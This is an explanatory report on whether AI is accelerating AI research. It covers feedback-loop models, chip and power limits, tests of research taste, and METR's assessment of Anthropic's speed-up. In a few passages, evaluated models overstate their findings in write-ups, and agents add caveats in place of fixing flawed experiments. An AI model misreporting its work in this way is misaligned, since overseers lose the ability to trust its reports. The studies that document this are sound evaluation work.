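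Chess gives this some plausibility. From the 1980s until the late 2010s, the ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, although computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64% at any level, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A software feedback loop also depends on gains in efficiency rather than in ratings. By the estimate for the Stockfish program described earlier, if research effort grew in proportion to efficiency, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make improvement more than 500 times as fast, compared with twice as fast under the logarithmic rule. That would still fall short of an explosion, but by much less than the logarithmic rule implies.

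Nathan Lambert expects losses at several points in the self-improvement loop, and in Interconnects in March 2026 he called the process "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that AI models are becoming central to building their successors, but thinks friction will keep each round of improvement from amplifying the next, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert's main reason is that agents working in parallel get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If n workers can divide a share p of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes 1/((1−p) + p/n) times as fast. With p at 90%, ten agents work 5.3 times as fast as one, forty work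 8.2 times as fast, and the speedup stays below ten times however many agents are added.

In Anthropic's study of weak supervision, giving each agent a different starting direction reduced such repetition and took little effort. Amdahl's law also concerns the number of workers. A faster model shortens any sequential part of a project that consists of thinking, so the limit remains only where the sequence consists of experiments or human decisions. Lambert expects human decisions to remain, because people will still choose which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, but he considers this a small source of friction compared with the others.

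Returns can also fall because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary components that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times more efficient. A component may also be near its own ceiling. For instance, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI works through the tasks it is good at, then slows until it learns to improve the others. A few months of rapid gains would be hard to distinguish from the start of an intelligence explosion.

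### How strong the loop is now

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects very rapid progress, and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He charts the loop's strength using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own calibration, described earlier, put the loop much closer to the threshold for self-sustaining improvement.

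The model multiplies three quantities: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve capability, and how much capability adds to research effort. If the product is above 1, the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues set the first quantity to 1, because effort and efficiency had both been tripling every year. They estimated the second from how models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen with training compute. To gauge the third, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher on the index. By their estimate of the second quantity, a 16-point gain takes about twelve times as much effective compute, so the newer model would have to make research about twelve times as productive as the older one did to sustain the loop.

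They used a fourfold speed-up, though they consider it too high. The figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times.

| Research speed-up over the 16 points | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 1 | Already sustains itself |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
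| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 7.3 times |

Naam's range of five to ten corresponds to a real speed-up of between 1.3 and 1.6 times. That is a defensible reading of the surveys, especially as faster coding speeds up only the labour part of research. But every uncertainty in the model also applies to this estimate. If efficiency has been growing not threefold but tenfold a year, the highest estimate for AI software as a whole, the first quantity rises from 1 to 2.1. Every shortfall in the table then halves, and a fourfold speed-up is already enough for the loop to sustain itself.

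The choice of capability measure also affects what such comparisons seem to show. The capability index rises by about the same number of points each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so it follows a straight line when compute grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, has instead grown exponentially since 2019, according to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The same models can therefore seem to improve steadily on one chart and explosively on another, which is a good reason not to infer the presence or absence of an explosion from the shape of a curve. The choice of measure has less effect on estimates of the loop's strength, because capability enters that calculation once as an output and once as an input, and its units cancel.

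The choice of period does affect the result, because an average over 16 points hides any change along the way. Suppose research became four times as fast overall, but one of the two doublings came with the last four points. The loop's strength over those four points would be 1.1, just above the threshold, although the average over all 16 is still 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Naam's figure is best taken as a rough measure of the loop's average strength during 2025 and early 2026, when people still did much of the research.

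### Chips, power and training time

If software alone can't sustain the self-improvement loop, the loop's pace depends on how fast companies can add hardware. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued, the number of frontier-sized training runs the world's chips could carry out would fall by roughly a quarter every year. AI systems that do research also need chips, so they compete with experiments for compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

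Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

Improving A helps only while A is below T. After that, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become, so a fixed stock of chips is a practical ceiling. Real algorithms depend less on scale than this, but they seem to depend on it partly, since most past gains have been found to come from changes that work best in large models.

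Money could run short before chips do. A $1 billion expense that triples every year reaches $59 trillion after ten years, around half of the world's current annual output. Spending can't keep growing at that pace for another decade unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that it might. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a skilled office worker, it could earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips.

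In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of this economic loop adds to that of the software loop. With the software loop at 0.56, the economic loop would have to contribute only 0.44 for the two to sustain an acceleration. But the economic loop can run only as fast as people build factories, data centres and power stations, and some of these projects face local opposition, which led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Slower growth in compute would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. Whitfill and colleagues include that link in their forecasts, but their model assumes that a software-only explosion can't happen, so it can't be used to test whether one is possible.

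Training runs take time even when chips are plentiful. A run updates the network in a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so adding chips shortens it only up to a point. A leading model now takes three months to train, but if software became ten times more efficient, a company could train an equally capable one in nine days. It could instead use part of the gain to train a model with about three times the effective compute in 28 days. Each generation would then arrive sooner than it does now, but improve by less than if the run still took three months.

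## Can AI systems choose and judge research?

A company that can't afford every experiment needs research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic thinks people are still better at this than its models.

The views described so far differ on whether that lead will last. People who expect fast improvement think AI will learn taste as it learns other skills, and that AI systems can then judge each other's research. People who think improvement depends on the evaluator reply that evaluators are worst at judging what to study and what to believe. If AI never learns taste, millions of AI researchers could produce results much faster than people can decide which ones to build on.

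### Whole research projects

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper that introduced the method, ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

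This is a hard standard, because researchers publish the methods that worked. Most human teams with the same budget would probably also have failed to match this method. The test used only one method, so the percentages could be quite different for another. The overstated write-ups are more worrying for self-improvement than the low scores, because a loop that relied on its own reports would have adopted methods that hardly helped.

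Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that have no single score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference submissions on a scale of 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

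The agents handled the engineering better than expected. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with, but the agents rejected them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

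Kirgis and colleagues point out that the evidence doesn't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. That bias probably doesn't explain scores this low, since both papers also broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, failed in much the same way on one of the questions. Newer models may do better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

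### Judging proposals

Judging an idea before anyone has tested it is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Researchers from outside that discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time.

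With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If 19 models all guessed at random, the best would on average score about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to think for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It did worst when both proposals answered the same question. On these pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

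The human figure of 77% describes the clearest cases. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the experts were right. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

Strong general ability does not seem to give a model this skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, yet both scored near chance on this skill. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be similarly uneven. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

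Another approach is to compare AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. The models covered the tasks and kinds of method that the field took up, but rarely arrived at its specific approaches. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, gave the worst marks to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that the models hadn't found better ideas that the field missed. These marks are still opinions about untested ideas. An earlier project, *TastyBench*, tried to avoid opinions by having models predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the project's developers suspect that citations are also a flawed measure of taste.

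### Choosing the next step

Models appear to do better at smaller choices, such as what to do next in a research session. Anthropic examined 129 moments from January to March 2026 when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took what turned out to be a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

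Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of beating that choice. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held across all of a researcher's decisions, the best model would match the researcher only if about two-thirds of the decisions were detours.

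The rise from 51% to 64%, about 17 more wins, is more informative than either figure alone because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. The judge was also a Claude model and might favor suggestions like its own, though the 20% result shows that it doesn't always favor AI suggestions.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, provide stronger evidence because they ran the experiments that the models chose. They built eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. To separate choosing experiments from programming them, they had each model or human expert describe experiments in words, and the same AI programmer carried them out and reported back. Each model or expert had 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much of that time a model needed to match the score of the best human attempt at the task.

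The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, so they are rapidly getting faster at reaching the level of a good human solution. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so they are improving more gradually at going beyond that level.

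EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed everyday work tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so by October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

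The task lengths and success rates are both estimates. Researchers also decide which tasks to give agents, so the mix may have changed as they learned what agents do well. These tests mostly measure how well agents carry out research that somebody else has chosen. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people still set its priorities and "judge which ideas and results to pursue".

Anthropic's weak supervision study, described earlier, is still the most impressive result for AI-chosen methods. The agents designed every experiment and did far better than two human researchers, but people chose the problem and the scoring method.

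### The difference a score makes

These results mostly fit together if we ask how well the AI could check its own progress.

| Test | How the AI could check its progress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weak supervision | A score for every submission | Recovered 97% of the gap, against 23% for two researchers |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, score visible | A reliable score after each experiment | Opus 5.0 was 1.12 times as efficient as experts |
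| Jaffe and Sherburn, score hidden | Tests it made up itself | Opus 5.0 was 0.54 times as efficient |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Reviews by other AI systems | Two rejections |
| Baig and colleagues | No feedback | 60%, against 77% for people |

The two middle rows with Opus 5.0 are the best evidence for this explanation because they compare the same model on the same four tasks. In the second version, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data used for practice scores. The model had to guess what would count as success and build its own tests, and its efficiency fell by about half. The efficiency of an older model, Opus 4.5, fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score while they worked, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

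A visible score lets developers train models on a task, as earlier sections described. It also helps during the work, because an agent that picks a poor experiment soon finds out and can try another. The only feedback given to the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied was reviewers saying that the paper wasn't good enough, and the agents didn't find a better direction.

The explanation is incomplete, because some work is harder even when the goal is clear. Epoch AI's task had a measurable result, yet both models fell far short. Code for running finished models is also fairly easy to time and test, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks involving such code, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs.

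Epoch AI's target was an invention, and combining known parts may not have been enough to reach it. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions in their study by how new they were. Most followed known recipes or combined published parts, and some changed a part. None contained a component that was missing from the literature, but neither did any of the human solutions. The experts did well without inventing anything, so these tasks are weak evidence of who is better at inventing.

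### Whether cheap experiments can replace taste

Some people think taste will matter less as experiments get cheaper. Suppose one idea in a hundred works for a researcher with poor taste, and one in ten for a researcher with good taste. The first needs 100 experiments on average to find an idea that works, and the second needs ten. Good taste then saves $900 if each experiment costs $10, and $90 million if each costs $1 million. Taste therefore matters least in the small, fast experiments that agents already run in large numbers, and most in deciding what to put into a large training run.

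Anthropic bases a version of this argument on the history of AI. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic therefore expects acceleration even if Claude never acquires good taste, with people spending most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets its direction. By Amdahl's law, human choices would limit the speedup to 20 times if that fraction is 5%, and to about 11 times if it is 9%.

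The fraction may not stay that small. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. When agents produce ten times as many results, people have to decide which results to believe and build on, so the human work grows along with the automated work.

Trying every idea, or choosing among them with poor taste, makes results less trustworthy as well as more expensive. Suppose 1,000 ideas go through a test that passes 90% of the ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. If only 1% of the ideas work, nine good ones pass along with about 50 bad ones, so 85% of the apparent discoveries are false. If 10% work, 90 good ones pass along with 45 bad ones, so a third are false.

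Repeating the test on the 59 ideas that passed would leave about eight good ones and two or three bad ones, with little extra work. This works if the false results were due to chance. But an agent has to think of repeating the test. In TasteVal, the best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, though it should be easy to train a model to do so. Repetition doesn't help when a method works only on small models or when every test has the same flaw, and noticing these problems takes judgement.

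The projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied give another reason for doubt. The agents abandoned good ideas after weak tests, even though they had money and time left. More compute would not have helped, because they didn't use the resources they already had.

On balance, cheap experiments can make up for a good deal of poor research judgment where results can be scored reliably, but for much less otherwise. They also can't show which question to ask. People could therefore remain better than AI at choosing problems for some time, while AI takes over most of the choices within each project.

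More thinking might also substitute for taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to predict results and list conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose 1.38-fold at 53% higher cost, though the 95% interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no improvement. If the gain is real, part of what people call taste is a matter of effort, which AI companies can increase by spending more.

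### A test that would settle it

No study has let AI choose its own research problems and then checked, at full scale, whether it chose well. An AI company could run such a study with three groups of identical agents, each given the same amount of compute. Experienced researchers would direct the first group, and an AI system would direct the second. The third would pick at random from the AI system's proposals. The company would then use each group's results in larger models and compare those models on abilities that none of the groups had measured.

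If the second group did as well as the first, the loop would no longer need people to supply taste. If the third did as well as both, taste would hardly matter at that level of compute. If people did clearly better, and continued to do so as the AI systems improved, that would be strong evidence for a lasting human bottleneck.

The comparison would need about 200 pairs of projects to reliably distinguish a 60% win rate from an even contest. OpenRSI, a research community that is building a benchmark for AI research agents, plans one task that needs 18,432 hours of H100 chip time per run. At $2.50 an hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn used, one such run for each of the 400 projects would cost about $18 million in total, and a real project would need many runs. A leading AI company could pay for that, but few others could. OpenRSI's benchmark will use fixed scoring to compare agents with existing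 human recipes, so it will test research at a realistic scale but not the choice of problem.

A cheaper test would use experiments that companies run anyway. Before each one, the company would record what its researchers and an AI system each predict, then compare both predictions with the result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI predictions, without the human comparison, on 1,173 experiments. The best models removed about half of the removable error in a baseline that assumes the next score will equal the last. If the trend continues, models will have removed 90% of it by about October 2030. A company's records would include results from large models, which public benchmarks lack. But the records would omit ideas that nobody thought worth trying, so they couldn't show whether AI would have chosen better problems.

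## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what drives the speed-up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Progress would not have sped up this much as AI took over more of the work if practical limits were already holding the company's research back. Researchers who have reanalysed the result mostly accept the faster pace but disagree about its cause, and the cause affects whether the pace will keep rising.

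### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

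The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
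| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A speed-up of 1.9 times would mean that Anthropic has made nearly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year, while 1.1 times would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offers two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

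The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump in capability at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a pace 1.63 times the earlier one fits well. Mythos models are larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, so some of the year's gain may have come from an increase in size that the company can't repeat every year.

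AECI scores measure performance on well-specified tasks, and METR considers their link to wider abilities uncertain. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

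Because of the redactions, the public evidence is much stronger for some conclusions than for others. Outsiders can argue over the 1.9 figure because METR published the chart behind it, but they can't check METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They also can't check the finding most relevant to practical limits, which, in Lorica's summary, is that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

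### How much faster researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took no part in the assessment, works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

1. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better software has to supply the whole increase in effective compute. If software provided half of the earlier growth, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it provided two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
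2. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, and experiment compute grows no faster than before, research effort rises with the square root of labour. Software that improves two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. At the faster pace, ideas also get harder to find sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, researchers may need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

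Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many employees would achieve less than that. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate.

The result of the second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. Reducing it to one-third, as company spending might suggest, raises the range to 8–27. Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain, and it is based on the assumption that labour was the only input that grew faster. We can use direct evidence on researchers' productivity to test whether AI has really helped that much.

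### Code, surveys and a randomised trial

The best-known productivity figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. According to Winsome Marketing's summary, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Neither figure measures how much more research gets done. An engineer who can produce code with little effort will do work that wasn't worth doing before, such as making an extra chart or testing an unpromising idea. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in October 2025 that AI could write 90% of the code and still make engineers less than twice as productive, because much of the additional code would have little value.

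Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research an eightfold rise in code output implies. His model treats research as a combination of coding and other work, such as planning and interpreting results. If each took half of a researcher's time before AI, and neither can easily replace the other (σ = 0.5), coding must become about 23 times as fast for code output to rise eightfold. Researchers then spend about a sixth of their time on coding, do two-thirds more of everything else, and get about 2.75 times as much research done. If coding can easily replace other work (σ = 3), researchers spend nearly all their time on coding, and the same formula gives about three times as much research.

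So eight times as much code corresponds to roughly three times as much research, well short of a tenfold gain, if the code is as useful as the model assumes. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. The code figures are also from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's models improved between then and the end of METR's visit in October.

Surveys are no more reliable. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The informal twelvefold estimate may have similar problems.

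A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing models. Four such gains, if they multiplied, would make researchers about ten times as fast. However, the pilot doesn't measure the total gain from AI, because nobody in the comparison worked without it and making a script faster is the kind of clearly scored task at which AI does best.

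### Experiment compute as a second cause

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers could have doubled the pace of progress while becoming less than ten times as productive, if they also had more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute to test those ideas.

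Tadepalli uses the labour-compute model from earlier, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also increases experiment compute K times, software improves K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast.

| Pace of software progress | Labour needed if only labour grows | Labour needed if experiment compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|
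| 2 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 7.4 times | 3 times |

A threefold gain in labour, as in Kwa's model, would therefore roughly double overall progress, if we ignore the extra work needed as ideas get harder to find.

In the formula, AI accounts for 55% of the joint effect and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions gives 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute. The remaining 20% has other causes.

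The 44% figure assumes that compute has a constant marginal cost, so each additional chip for experiments costs Anthropic the same as the last. This is probably false, because chips are scarce and those used for experiments can't also train models or serve customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, describes how AI's share changes if the marginal cost rises. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubled. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then be 64%. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even when the marginal cost rises fourfold per doubling.

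Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute into experiments. That delay alone could explain AI accounting for 80% of the joint effect only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli considers that unlikely, because few decisions matter more to a leading AI company than how it allocates compute. Interviews in METR's report are consistent with more experimentation. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work.

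This argument relies on incentives rather than a direct measurement of Anthropic's experiment compute. Demand for chips to run AI agents has also risen sharply, at least at OpenAI, which could have left less compute for experiments. Even so, the public evidence alone can't support the 80% figure.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had produced more ideas to test, neither contribution would have occurred without AI, and it is reasonable to credit AI with both. But forecasting what happens when chips run short requires separating them. In this model, another doubling of labour with experiment compute fixed would make software progress only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli also concludes that limits on research compute would be a more effective form of regulation than METR's figure suggests.

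The same distinction matters for compute bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) counts the doubling as evidence against the tightest bottlenecks, on the grounds that growth in labour accelerated while growth in compute did not. With equal weights, the strictest cap considered earlier allowed research to go only twice as fast on fixed compute, which is inconsistent with software improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. But that inference no longer holds if experiment compute also grew faster. Either way, Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. He considers METR's result a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards.

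### A training method that arrived late

Anthropic might have sped up for a reason unrelated to AI's help with research. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) compares Anthropic with OpenAI in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments started that year. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025.

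Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of OpenAI's acceleration. Nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's similar acceleration may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, with large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later at Anthropic. If AI were now speeding up AI research, one might expect progress in the leading models to have accelerated twice, to four times the original pace, but each company has sped up only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an earlier acceleration on three of four capability measures and also links it to reasoning models.

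This explanation is plausible for the start of Anthropic's acceleration. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025, and its 80% estimate applies only to the current acceleration. One cause could have started the faster pace and another could now be sustaining it. But OpenAI's faster pace lasted, so a change of method can raise the pace for a long time without a feedback loop. The public data can't show which account is right, because both predict roughly what has happened so far.

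### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to judge what is causing a speed-up, because it includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

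In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

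Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is partly a forecast and doesn't show how much of the past year's progress came from AI. Because automation only has to be a plausible cause, Anthropic could meet the threshold even if AI contributed less than half of that progress.

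### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

Future changes in pace may be harder to detect. Anthropic notes that when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. AECI has the same problem, because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks.

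Progress is harder to detect on a benchmark that models have nearly solved. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, and a new model doubles the odds of success on each. If the old model solved 100 tasks, the new one should solve about 133, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. If the old model solved 190, the new one should solve about 195, which could easily happen by chance even if the new model were no better.

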